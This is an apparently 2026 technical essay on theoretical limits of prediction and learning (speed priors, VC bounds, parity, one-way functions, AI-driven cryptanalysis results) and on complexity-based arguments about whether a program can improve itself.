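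Yet a polynomial-time program can print this sequence, because the program consists of the supposed fast approximation and a few extra lines. By the error bound above, the predictor should then make only logarithmically many errors.

Suppose the program has 1,000 bits and takes $n^4$ steps to print $n$ symbols. Under the variant, the predictor can make at most $1{,}000 + 4\log_2 n$ errors, plus a small constant for the inexact weights. That allows about 1,044 errors on the first 2,000 symbols, but the predictor gets all 2,000 wrong, so the fast approximation cannot exist.

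Most of this argument applies to predictors in general, not just those based on speed priors. Any predictor that eventually succeeds on every sequence computable in polynomial time must itself take longer than polynomial time. Otherwise, one could use it to compute, in polynomial time, a sequence on which it always fails. Similarly, a predictor that succeeds on every computable sequence cannot be computable, which is a second reason why no computer can run Solomonoff induction. Shane Legg proved a related theorem that powerful predictors must also be complex.

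We can avoid the contradiction by limiting which sources the predictor has to handle. Filan and colleagues describe a predictor that Vladimir Vovk constructed in 1989. Its user must fix limits on the source's running time and program length in advance. The predictor runs in polynomial time and handles every source within those limits, but it can fail on sources whose running time is a higher polynomial.

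*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes the established Bayesian view as holding that inductive inference has only a relative justification and that no learning method is universal. The restriction to computable sources, which was meant to get around this, does so only for a predictor that is not itself computable.

### The factor hidden in "polynomial time"

The adversarial sequence shows that some data take a lot of computation to predict, but other data may take less. Filan and colleagues prove that if a polynomial-time program generates the data, then Schmidhuber's prior can be approximated in polynomial time along that sequence. The variant takes exponential time, which is much better than doubly exponential. This doesn't conflict with the impossibility proof, because the polynomial depends on the sequence and no single polynomial works for all such sequences.

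For Schmidhuber's prior, "polynomial time" sounds practical until we count the steps. Suppose the true program $p$ takes $f(n)$ steps to print $n$ symbols. It guarantees the data a weight of $2^{-2|p|}/f(n)$. To approximate the weight within a fraction $\varepsilon$, the computer has to run phases until the remainder $2^{-k}$ is below $\varepsilon$ times that amount. This requires

$$k \approx 2|p| + \log_2 f(n) + \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$$

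phases, which take at least about $2^{2|p|} f(n)/\varepsilon$ steps. The theorem gives the cost as $O(f(n)\log n)$ because $|p|$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants for any one sequence.

For a 60-bit program, the factor $2^{2|p|}$ is $2^{120}$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{36}$. A computer running $10^{18}$ steps a second would take 42 billion years to run that many steps, about three times the age of the universe.

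| Length of the true program | Factor for finding it by Levin search | Factor for approximating Schmidhuber's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | $10^{6}$ | $10^{12}$ |
| 40 bits | $10^{12}$ | $10^{24}$ |
| 60 bits | $10^{18}$ | $10^{36}$ |
| 100 bits | $10^{30}$ | $10^{60}$ |

Levin search takes less computation because it can stop at the first program that fits the data. Approximating the prior also requires making sure that the many longer programs that fit don't outweigh that one. The theorem also covers approximating the weight of the less likely continuation, which multiplies the bound by roughly another $n^4$.

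### Newer results on bounded prediction

*Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) makes better use of the same idea by changing what the predictor conditions on. Its method samples programs at random, gives each one the older data as input, and keeps those whose output matches the most recent few bits. The more obvious method requires the output to match everything seen so far, which almost never happens. A random program matches 20 recent bits about once in a million tries, to within a constant factor, because some short programs just print those bits. The older data can still affect the prediction, since programs can read them.

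From this they build a family of predictors, indexed by the exponent of the polynomial that limits the programs' running time. Every member runs in polynomial time, without any unproven assumption. If some efficient algorithm can predict the next bit of a source to a given accuracy, then some member of the family can too. This is a prediction counterpart of Levin search. As with Levin search, a large hidden constant may make it too slow in practice, which they concede. The adversarial construction still produces a sequence that defeats each member, though a member with a larger exponent can predict that sequence.

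They also prove a stronger result: a single algorithm can predict every source that runs within a given time $t$, in time polynomial in $t$. This is consistent with the general lesson, because the predictor is given $t$ and may take longer than the source. If the source is 1,000 bits long and emits one bit at a time, and the predictor must be within 0.1 of the true probabilities at 90% of positions, the bound on the data needed is around $10^{14}$ symbols, ignoring constants and logarithms. A second version lowers the bound to about a million symbols, but the exponent of its running time is then inversely proportional to the fraction of positions where it may fail, here 10%.

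However, the stronger result assumes that a computer can efficiently approximate the length of the shortest fast program for a string. This assumption is false if cryptography is secure. Impagliazzo and Levin (1990), in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances*, had already concluded that "universal extrapolation is possible precisely when cryptography is not", because both depend on whether one-way functions exist. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, see no contradiction between this limit and the success of machine learning. The guarantees that secure cryptography rules out cover every small circuit, and nobody has shown that the learning algorithms used in practice meet them.

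*Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, June 2026) avoids the assumption by requiring the learner to predict only a yes-or-no label for each item, rather than the data itself. The items may come from any process that runs within a given polynomial time, and may depend on each other in complicated ways. A fixed rule from a known class determines the labels. A single algorithm learns under all such processes, provided that it has a subroutine for finding a rule that fits the labelled examples. The algorithm runs in polynomial time if the class of rules is simple enough.

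Voitovych and colleagues compare their algorithm to Levin search, and it has a similar exponential factor, this time in the number of errors. Up to a constant, the bound is

$$d \log T + d \cdot K^2 \cdot 2^{K},$$

where $T$ is the number of items, $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest fast program for the process, and $d$ measures how rich the class of rules is. For $K = 60$ and $d = 1$, the second term is about $4 \times 10^{21}$, so the guarantee is empty until the learner has seen more items than that. They mention another algorithm that replaces the second term with $d \cdot K$, only 60 in this example, but it takes time exponential in $T$. The learner can make few errors or run fast, and neither guarantee offers both.

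Approximating Solomonoff induction can also lead to large errors on particular sources. Suppose a predictor is trained to imitate Solomonoff induction and comes close on average, with a small divergence $\eta$ between the two. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves a lower bound on the worst-case error that grows almost like $\eta \cdot 2^K$ for some sources of complexity $K$. Such a source has a weight of only about $2^{-K}$ in the average, so the predictor can do very badly on it while the average divergence stays small.

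A learner can also need less data when the function it is learning has a limited running time. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) considers data in which arbitrary inputs alternate with the values that a fixed function gives for them. Its general bound on Solomonoff induction's errors at selected positions is exponential in the length of the program that picks out the pattern. If the function runs within a fixed computable time limit, the bound for its values becomes polynomial in the length of its program, although the predictor remains uncomputable.

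### Always a better learner, but how much better?

An optimist about self-improvement could argue from the adversarial sequence that an AI improving its own learning algorithm need never run out of better algorithms to find, because no efficient learner is best at everything.

The improvement the proof guarantees can be worthless. We can add one rule to any efficient predictor: if the original has made at least one prediction and has been wrong every time, the new version predicts the opposite of what the original would. The new version makes only one error on the sequence that the original got wrong at every step. It takes almost no extra time and makes at most one additional error on any other sequence. A programmer could find this improvement in a minute. The new version has an adversarial sequence of its own, which calls for another patch, and the process can continue forever without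 producing a predictor that is noticeably better at forecasting the weather or writing code.

The theorem doesn't show whether useful improvements are hard or easy to find, because it compares predictors by whether they succeed on every sequence in a class. It doesn't measure the effort of finding a better predictor, or the gain on the data that an AI actually encounters.

For the same reason, the theorem doesn't establish a ceiling on machine learning. The sequence that a predictor fails on is constructed from that predictor's own code, and few natural sources produce data this way. Encrypted messages come closest, since people design them to look unpredictable to anyone without the key. A learner that fails to predict those could still improve a great deal at science and engineering, including designing its successor.

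## Lower bounds on learning and the assumptions behind them

A sequence built to defeat one predictor may be easy for another, but other limits apply to every learner. Some concern the amount of data a learner needs, and they hold even with unlimited computation. Others concern computing time, and most of those depend on unproved conjectures. One of these conjectures was the exponential-time hypothesis, which AI systems refuted in October 2026.

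### How many examples a learner needs

Suppose a learner sees labelled examples drawn at random, such as emails marked as spam or not spam, and must find a rule that labels new ones correctly. The only assumption about the right rule is that it belongs to a certain class. The VC dimension of the class, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of items that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes if the number exceeds a threshold" have VC dimension 1, because they can label a single number either way, but no such rule labels the smaller of two numbers yes and the larger no.

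If the VC dimension is $d$, a learner may need on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ examples before its error rate falls to $\varepsilon$. Suppose $d = 1{,}001$, and take a set of 1,001 items that the rules can label in every way. One item comes up 96% of the time, the other 1,000 share the remaining 4% equally, and coin tosses decide the labels of those 1,000. Among 12,500 examples the rare items come up about 500 times, so on average at least 500 of them never appear. Even the most intelligent learner can only guess the labels of the missing items, because they were set by coin tosses, and it gets half of them wrong on average. Those 500 items account for 2% of all future draws, so the average error is at least 1%. The same reasoning gives an average error of at least $\varepsilon$ for any number of examples up to $(d-1)/(8\varepsilon)$.

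This limit is mild. Suppose the right rule is an 800-bit program, and the learner picks any 800-bit program that fits all the examples. A program that errs more than 1% of the time fits $m$ random examples with probability at most $0.99^m$. There are at most $2^{800}$ such programs, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most $2^{800} \times 0.99^m$, which is below one in a thousand for $m = 56{,}000$. So 56,000 examples are almost always enough to learn the rule to within 1% error, but Levin search would need about $10^{244}$ steps to find an 800-bit program. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the program's length, while the search time grows exponentially.

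The lower bound also describes the worst case, in which the rule and the mix of items are the hardest for the learner. Neural networks with far more parameters than training examples often generalise well, which is consistent with the bound because ordinary data are not the worst case.

### A simple world that takes $2^n$ trials

An AI that runs experiments chooses what to try next, which can make its data much more informative than random examples. Theorists measure such a learner by its regret, which is how much worse it does than the best policy for its environment. We might hope for low regret in any environment that has a short description and no irreversible mistakes.

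*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) gives a counterexample to any regret bound that grows more slowly than total time and is polynomial in the length of the world's description and the time needed to move between states. In the example, the world is a terminal with a secret $n$-bit password, which the agent types one bit at a time. A wrong password returns the agent to the start. The right one takes it to the only state that gives a reward, which continues for as long as the agent stays there. A program of little more than $n$ bits describes this world completely, and an agent that knows the password can get from any state to any other in about $n$ steps. But an agent that doesn't know it needs on the order of $2^n$ trials, which for a 40-bit password is about 550 billion on average.

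The agent has only 40 bits to learn, but it learns them slowly. Its first attempt yields less than a ten-billionth of a bit on average, because it almost always rules out only one of a trillion passwords.

The number of experiments an AI needs to do AI research depends on how much it learns from each result. Suppose a training method involves 40 design choices with two options each. If each choice affects performance independently of the others, and the AI can measure performance precisely, it can find the best combination with 41 training runs, one as a baseline and one for each change. If the choices interact so that only one combination does any better than the rest, the AI may have to try nearly all of the roughly one trillion combinations. Real training runs usually produce a graded score, which makes them more like the first case, but we can't tell from the theory how close they are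 to it.

Faster thinking doesn't shorten a training run. An AI that needs 41 week-long runs could finish them in a week by doing them all at once on enough hardware. But if each run depends on the result of the previous one, they take 41 weeks.

Irreversible mistakes, which Kosoy calls traps, are worse still. Suppose action A leads to permanent reward and action B to permanent failure in one possible world, and the reverse is true in another. An agent that can't find out which world it is in before it acts has no strategy that does well in both. An AI can avoid some of these traps by testing changes on a copy of itself.

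### Functions that look random without the key

A learner may have all the data it needs and still lack the time to use them, and cryptography provides the clearest cases. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs. No one has proved that such functions exist, but if they do, cryptographers can use them to build pseudorandom functions, which Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced in the 1980s. Anyone with a pseudorandom function's secret key can compute it quickly, but without the key, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish it from a function whose values were chosen at random, even if the algorithm can obtain its values at any inputs.

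No efficient learner can predict a pseudorandom function. Suppose one could predict it with 60% accuracy. We could then take a box that contains either a pseudorandom function or coin tosses, train the learner on it, and check 1,000 predictions on new inputs. About 500 would be right with coin tosses, give or take about 16, and about 600 with the pseudorandom function. This test would distinguish the two, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function.

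With a 128-bit key and one bit of output per example, 150 examples are almost certainly enough to determine the key, since the chance that any wrong key fits them all is only about one in four million. But finding it by trying every key takes up to $2^{128}$ attempts, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$.

Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant extended this kind of result to much simpler functions in 1989. Their argument uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the owner of a private key can decrypt it. Anyone can produce unlimited training data by encrypting random bits and pairing each encrypted message with its bit. A learner that found a good rule from these examples could read other people's messages. So if the encryption is secure, no efficient learner can find such a rule, even though a short one exists, which is to decrypt with the private key.

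Kearns and Valiant showed that small Boolean formulas, finite automata and shallow networks of threshold units can all carry out a suitable form of decryption. If problems such as breaking RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, are hard, then a shallow neural network can compute rules that no training method could find from examples in a reasonable time. This holds even if the learner can give its answer in any form and only has to do slightly better than guessing. A large quantum computer could break RSA, so this bound doesn't apply to a learner that has one. Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov later derived similar bounds from problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. No fast quantum method is known for these problems in the general case.

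### The parity problem

Some lower bounds need no unproven assumption but apply only to certain methods. The standard example is parity. The secret is one of the $2^n$ subsets of the positions in an $n$-bit string. A string's label is 1 if it has an odd number of ones in the secret positions, and 0 otherwise.

The secret is easy to find from clean examples. Suppose $n = 3$ and the learner sees that 110 has label 1, 011 has label 1 and 111 has label 0. Let $s_i$ be 1 if position $i$ belongs to the secret and 0 otherwise. Then $s_1 + s_2$ is odd, $s_2 + s_3$ is odd and $s_1 + s_2 + s_3$ is even. The first and third conditions give $s_3 = 1$. The second then gives $s_2 = 0$, and the first gives $s_1 = 1$, so the secret consists of the first and third positions.

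This method, called Gaussian elimination, works for any $n$. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) gives its running time as on the order of $m n^2$ for $m$ examples. For $n = 100$, 110 random examples determine the secret with probability above 99.9%, and solving the equations takes about a million steps.

In the statistical query model, which Kearns introduced in 1993, the learner can query the average of any quantity over all examples, such as how often the label agrees with the first bit, but it cannot see individual examples. Each answer is accurate to within some tolerance $\tau$. Many practical methods work roughly like this. In particular, the gradient used to train a neural network is an average over examples.

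A learner that sees only averages learns almost nothing about a secret parity from each query. A query amounts to asking how well some function correlates with the label, and the answer only has to be accurate to within a tolerance $\tau$. The squares of a function's correlations with all $2^n$ parities add up to at most 1, so at most $1/\tau^2$ parities can have a correlation above $\tau$ with it. If the secret is any other parity, zero is an accurate enough answer, and that answer rules out only those $1/\tau^2$ candidates. With a tolerance of 0.001, one such query rules out at most a million. For $n = 100$ there are about $10^{30}$ candidates, so the learner needs about $10^{24}$ queries to find a secret that Gaussian elimination recovers from 110 examples.

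This exponential bound is proven, but the task is easy for a program that does elimination. An AI trained by gradient descent can write such a program when it works on a problem, so the bound doesn't apply to it then. Even gradient descent can escape the bound in principle. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon showed in 2020 that training on one example at a time, with high enough precision and a specially constructed network, can imitate any efficient learner.

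Ran Raz proved a comparable limit on memory in 2016. A parity learner with less than about $n^2/25$ bits needs exponentially many examples. For $n = 1{,}000$ that threshold is 40,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes, and any real computer has far more. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow 2026) lists results that an OpenAI model had produced by October 2026, including a bound of this type for regression on noiseless data.

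### Parity with noise

Elimination stops working if some labels are wrong, because it adds equations together and an error in one spreads to every sum that includes it. Suppose $n = 1{,}000$ and a random 10% of labels are wrong. The learner could repeatedly pick 1,000 examples and solve the equations as if every label were right, but it would need about $6 \times 10^{45}$ attempts to find a set with no wrong labels. Yet 2,500 examples contain more than enough information to identify the secret, because the true secret almost certainly agrees with more of the labels than any other candidate does.

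The best general method, which Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman published in 2003, takes $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ steps, only a little better than exponential. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) derives the hardness of another learning problem from this one, assuming that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm recovers a random secret with a constant probability of success once $n$ is large enough. According to *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy $k$-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026), researchers widely conjecture that the problem stays hard even if the share of wrong labels is only about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or one in a thousand when $n$ is a million.

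The difficulty here seems to come from the task rather than from any one method, but it still depends on what the learner knows. If only three of the 1,000 positions matter, there are about 166 million candidate rules, and a laptop can check them all against a few hundred noisy examples. A learner whose inductive bias favours rules with few variables would try these first.

### What would be learnable without one-way functions

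Impagliazzo and Levin concluded in 1990 that universal extrapolation is possible if and only if cryptography is impossible. This connects these lower bounds to Solomonoff induction.

Suppose first that one-way functions don't exist. Imagine a machine that picks a random program, runs it for up to $t$ steps with random coin tosses, and prints the output. The output is easy to compute from the random bits, so some efficient algorithm can invert this function on typical outputs. By a theorem of Impagliazzo and Michael Luby, an efficient algorithm can also choose nearly uniformly at random among all the inputs that fit. Given the data so far, it returns a program and coin tosses that would have produced them, and running that program further gives a prediction. The machine picks short programs more often, so this procedure is a version of Solomonoff induction restricted to programs that run within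 the time limit.

If one-way functions did not exist, then for any polynomial limit on running time and any required accuracy, some polynomial-time algorithm would predict the data from every source within that limit almost as well as a predictor that knew the source's program. The guarantee would cover typical data from the source, not every sequence it could produce. It might also hold only for infinitely many data sizes rather than all of them, because a one-way function must be hard to invert at every sufficiently large size.

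The algorithm would then be able to predict the pseudorandom functions used in encryption, for nearly every key. A source that draws a random key and prints values of such a function has a short program, because the key counts as coin tosses. The fixed part of a source's description would require more computation. A source with $L$ fixed bits makes up only about $2^{-L}$ of what random programs produce, and the inverter has to be accurate to within a fraction of that share, so the running time could still grow with $2^L$, as it does for speed priors.

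The opposite direction is shorter. If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom functions, and a source that prints their values defeats every efficient predictor.

Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved another equivalence in 2020. It concerns $K^t(x)$, the length of the shortest program that prints the string $x$ within $t$ steps, where $t$ is a fixed polynomial in the length of $x$. One-way functions exist if and only if $K^t$ is mildly hard to compute on average, meaning that every efficient algorithm gets it wrong on at least a small but noticeable fraction of strings.

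One half of their proof constructs a one-way function. The function takes a program and its length, runs the program for $t$ steps, and returns the length and whatever the program printed. Someone who could invert it could compute $K^t(x)$ by searching for a program of length 1 that prints $x$, then one of length 2, and so on until they found one. Together, the two halves show that finding the shortest program that quickly prints typical data is easy exactly when cryptography is impossible.

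### Which bounds kept their support in 2026

The exponential-time hypothesis (ETH) dates from 1999. Claude needed 14 million output tokens to find the core of Anthropic's refutation. Both Anthropic's and OpenAI's algorithms can count a formula's solutions as well as decide whether it has any. Simpler proofs followed within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described another a month later. Refuting ETH also refuted SETH, a stronger version of the hypothesis, because SETH implies ETH.

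At least one lower bound on learning was proved from an assumption that is now known to be false. *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size*, by Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues, concerns monotone formulas, which combine yes-or-no inputs using only AND and OR. It assumes that even randomised algorithms need exponential time for 3-SAT, and proves that learning formulas of size $n$ then takes at least $n^{\Omega(\log n)}$ steps if the learner must give its answer as a monotone circuit of limited size. For $n = 1{,}000$ this is around $10^{30}$ steps, ignoring constants. Anthropic's deterministic algorithm solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time, and deterministic algorithms are a special case of randomised ones, so the assumption is false. The bound might still be true, and a slightly weaker bound might be provable from a slightly weaker assumption, such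 as that no algorithm for 3-SAT is much faster than the new ones.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) constructs classes of VC dimension 1 for which a learner with unlimited computing needs only a few examples, but a fast learner needs as many as any chosen polynomial. The result assumes that NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, requires exponential time. This assumption is false if it means that 3-SAT takes $2^{cn}$ steps, but it has not been refuted if it means only that some problem in NP takes exponential time. Fortnow explains on Computational Complexity that the new algorithm doesn't speed up NP problems in general, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The best methods for the travelling salesman problem, for instance, still take roughly $2^n$ steps.

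Cryptography is protected for the same reason. Suppose a cipher has an $n$-bit key and a circuit of $n^2$ gates. Finding the key can be written as a 3-SAT problem with about $n^2$ variables, one for each gate. An algorithm that is subexponential in $n^2$ can still easily be slower than trying all $2^n$ keys, and OpenAI's algorithm is slower.

| Limit on learning | Unproven assumption | Status in December 2026 |
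|---|---|---|
| VC bound; password-guessing; parity from averages | None | Proved |
| Fast learners can't learn certain small circuits | NP problems have no efficient algorithms | Open |
| Pseudorandom functions; computing $K^t$ on average | One-way functions exist | Open |
| Parity with noise | No efficient method finds the secret | Open |
| Small formulas and automata | RSA or similar problems are hard | Open; false for quantum computers in the case of RSA |
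| Monotone formulas | 3-SAT takes exponential time, even with randomness | Assumption refuted |

The open assumptions differ in strength. If noisy parity is hard, or if any public-key scheme is secure, then one-way functions exist. If one-way functions exist, then P differs from NP. No one has proved the converse of any of these implications. P might differ from NP because rare instances are hard, while typical instances, which cryptography needs to be hard, are easy.

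William Gasarch, writing on the blog Computational Complexity, trusts P ≠ NP more than narrower conjectures about particular running times. One reason is that an efficient algorithm for satisfiability would solve every problem in NP, which he finds hard to believe. Disproving the conjecture that finding three numbers with a sum of zero takes about $n^2$ steps would not have that consequence. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, expects a proof of P ≠ NP before long, given how many other lower bounds AI systems proved that month. Such a proof would not settle whether one-way functions exist.

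### Broken ciphers and one-way functions

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies didn't name the algorithms or describe the methods. They said that the findings aren't an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, instead of several years from now.

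Breaking a cipher eliminates only one candidate one-way function, so it doesn't show that universal extrapolation is possible. That would require proving that no one-way functions exist, meaning that every easily computed function is easy to invert on typical inputs.

Levin found a single function that is one-way if any function is, much as Levin search is fast if any algorithm is. It splits its input into a program and some data, runs the program on the data for a fixed polynomial number of steps, and returns the program and the result. If some one-way function has a program of $L$ bits, a random input contains that program with probability about $2^{-L}$, and Levin's function is hard to invert on those inputs. Evaluating many copies side by side gives a function that is hard to invert on almost all inputs. The joint statement contains no evidence that AI systems can invert Levin's function.

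A practical attack can also succeed without refuting the asymptotic assumption. Deployed ciphers have fixed-size keys, so an attack that reduces the computation needed to break one of them by a factor of ten thousand may matter a great deal to its users without providing a polynomial-time method for larger keys.

In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for problems on structured lattices, which several post-quantum standards use. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), its running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows only slightly faster than a polynomial. Against the actual standards, it takes vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already infeasible. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) likewise concludes that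 the algorithm does not break lattice-based cryptography. But learning bounds are asymptotic, so any bound that relies on structured lattices has lost more support than the standards have, at least for quantum learners. Klivans and Sherstov used unstructured lattices, for which Anthropic found no better attack.

Public-key schemes are more vulnerable than cryptography as a whole because they need mathematical structure that lets anyone encrypt but only one person decrypt. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, calls their assumptions shaky. Impagliazzo used the name Minicrypt for a hypothetical world in which one-way functions exist but public-key encryption doesn't. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), raised that possibility in July 2026. He otherwise thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, since the world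 is only now choosing its new standards. In Minicrypt, Kearns and Valiant's argument would have no secure public-key scheme to rely on, but pseudorandom functions would still be unlearnable.

AI systems have also attacked ciphers that need less structure. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports a better attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher with a shared secret key. This version has fewer rounds of scrambling than full AES, which was not broken. The paper also reports an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. Green (2026), in *some notes about anthropics new results*, points out that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can check it by running the code.

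How much weight to give such survival is a matter of judgement. Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that stress-testing strengthens the field, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group treats Anthropic's failure to weaken unstructured lattices as meaningful evidence that they are secure. The exponential-time hypothesis is a reason for caution, since 27 years of human failure to refute it turned out to be poor evidence that it was true. A failed attack by an AI system that has already refuted well-known conjectures seems to be better evidence than a failed attack by people alone, though a more capable system might succeed next year.

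### Hard patterns and useful ones

If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm learns every efficiently computable pattern. This would rule out one route to a very fast takeoff, in which an AI discovers a universal learner that can find any such pattern in data with modest computation, then uses it to learn everything else. Self-improvement could not produce such a learner, because the bound covers every efficient algorithm that a successor could run.

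But a hardness result for a class of patterns shows only that some patterns in the class are hard to learn. Small circuits, for example, can compute ciphers, which are hard to learn, but also spelling rules, which are easy. Like the sequences built to defeat one predictor, the hard patterns needn't hold back an AI that learns how to build better AI. Human researchers on a limited budget have partly worked out by experiment which architectures train well, which data help and how to set a learning rate. No theorem shows that the rest of these patterns are as hard to learn as ciphers.

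No theorem shows that the rest are easy, either. Some improvements might depend on so many interacting choices that an AI could find them only by trial and error, like guessing a password. But a cipher is secure only if nearly every key is hard to find, whereas an AI can get a better training method from any improvement it does find, even if it can't find others.

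## What a program can gain and prove by rewriting itself

The lower bounds on learning concern programs that extract patterns from data. A program might also improve by rewriting its own code, without any new data. Sceptics have raised two general objections, both of which start from correct theorems. One is that a program can't give its successor information it doesn't have. The other is that it can't reliably tell whether a rewrite is an improvement.

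### Mahoney's bound on closed systems

Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, seeks a model of recursive self-improvement that excludes external advice on how to improve and external tests that pick the better versions. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reports Mahoney's definitions. A goal is a function that scores a program's output, and a program has the goal if extra running time can still raise its score and never lowers it. Given a special input, a self-improving program outputs a second program that does better by this score. The second program outputs a third in the same way, and so on forever.

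Mahoney proved that the Kolmogorov complexity of the $n$th version is at most $O(\log n)$ bits above that of the first. A program can print the $n$th version if it contains the first version, the number $n$, and a short loop that runs each version on the special input to get the next one. The complexity of the $n$th version therefore can't exceed the combined length of these parts. The loop has a fixed length, and about $\log_2 n + 2\log_2\log_2 n$ bits are enough to write $n$ in a form that marks its own end. That is about 30 bits for the millionth version and 41 for the billionth.

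The complexity can grow with $n$. In a reply on the same mailing list, McCabe (2008) quotes Peter de Blanc's example of a machine that copies itself and adds one to a model number stored in the copy. No two copies are identical, and only finitely many programs have a complexity below any given limit, so the copies' complexity eventually exceeds every limit, even though the copies don't do anything new.

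Mahoney's definition is also easy to satisfy. If the goal is to return large numbers, a program essentially qualifies if it doubles its input and writes a successor that triples it, which then writes one that quadruples it. In a message that Denis (2008) quotes, Mahoney concedes that his definitions don't separate a program that rewrites itself from an ordinary program whose results improve with running time. He adds that he wouldn't count machine learning as recursive self-improvement, because it uses information that wasn't available at the start.

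The bound doesn't apply to most forecasts of fast takeoff, because they involve AIs that read new data and run experiments. Even random input is enough for a program to exceed the bound, since a program that records a million coin tosses almost certainly gains about a million bits of complexity.

### Powerful predictors must be complex

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proves that a predictor which can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$ must itself have a complexity of at least $n$, up to a constant. This holds even if the predictor has unlimited time and data, and a sequence counts as learned if the predictor eventually stops making errors on it.

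The proof again uses the sequence that a predictor gets wrong at every step. The program that generates this sequence is only a few lines longer than the predictor's, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor can learn every sequence up to complexity $n$, this one must be more complex than $n$, because the predictor fails to learn it. The predictor's complexity can therefore be at most slightly below $n$.

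Legg also shows that about $n$ bits are enough. Some of the programs with up to $n$ bits print symbols forever, and his predictor has the number of these programs, $h$, built in. It runs all the programs in parallel until $h$ of them have printed enough symbols, then predicts with one that fits the data so far. Without $h$, the predictor couldn't determine when to stop running the programs and make a prediction. No program can compute $h$ for every $n$, because that would solve the halting problem.

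An argument against self-improvement combines the two theorems. A closed program gains almost no complexity, and a predictor must be complex to learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity. It seems to follow that a closed program can't become much more intelligent.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Complexity and Intelligence*, accepts that closed systems can't gain Kolmogorov complexity but denies that this complexity measures ability. Even if a solver needs high complexity to handle every problem up to a certain level, adding complexity doesn't necessarily make a solver better. Random bits, for example, add complexity as fast as anything can without improving the solver.

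Yudkowsky also points out that the theorems set an upper limit, and real programs may be far below it. A program with 500 internal states might in principle be able to tell which programs of up to about 500 states ever halt, but he would be astonished if any such program could do this for all programs of up to 50 states. A closed system could therefore improve enormously before the limit mattered.

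Yudkowsky's main example is a program that simulates the evolution of $10^{44}$ organisms, makes them compete, and prints the winner. However intricate the winner is, its complexity can't exceed the length of the program. A 400-bit program might also simulate a universe in which a civilisation arises and does science for trillions of years. Everything in the civilisation's libraries would follow from those 400 bits, yet the civilisation could solve problems that nobody could solve by looking at the program. Yudkowsky grants that it still couldn't solve some problems about small programs.

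A better program can be simpler than the one it replaces. A comment on the LessWrong post *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred measurements and draws straight lines between them, while the other calculates a parabola from the ball's starting position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity. The program that calculates the parabola needs less data and predicts the path better.

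Legg's theorem also allows this, because it concerns predictors that must learn every sequence up to some level of complexity. A very simple predictor can learn any sequence that repeats a fixed block of bits, even if the block is a million random bits long.

### How self-play raises skill

In tic-tac-toe, a program of perhaps 2,000 bits can find the best move in every position by playing each game to the end. It can store the results in a table of about 5,500 positions, which takes about 22,000 bits at four bits each. The table's Kolmogorov complexity is still at most about 2,000 bits, because the short program prints it. But a player with the table can look up a move instead of playing out the games.

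No computer can play out every game of Go, so a program that learns by self-play has to approximate. It plays against itself, records which positions tend to lead to wins, and adjusts a neural network to favour moves that reach them. The improved network plays better games, which give it better material to learn from. The program needs no human games, because the rules determine who won.

Another comment on the LessWrong post uses the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go this way. AlphaZero has almost the same Kolmogorov complexity after one game of self-play as after $10^{20}$ games, because the source code for the two versions differs only in the few characters that set the number of games. (This assumes that the code also fixes any random choices.) Yet the version trained on more games would play far better from the first move.

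The two versions differ greatly once we limit running time. The shortest program that plays at the trained level within a second per move probably has to contain something like the trained network, which can take hundreds of millions of bits. Kolmogorov complexity does not reflect this difference because it allows a program to repeat all the training before its first move.

A closed system can therefore turn computing time into skill, but it can't learn facts that its starting code doesn't determine. For example, if someone tosses a coin out of its sight, the system can't find out how the coin landed by improving itself.

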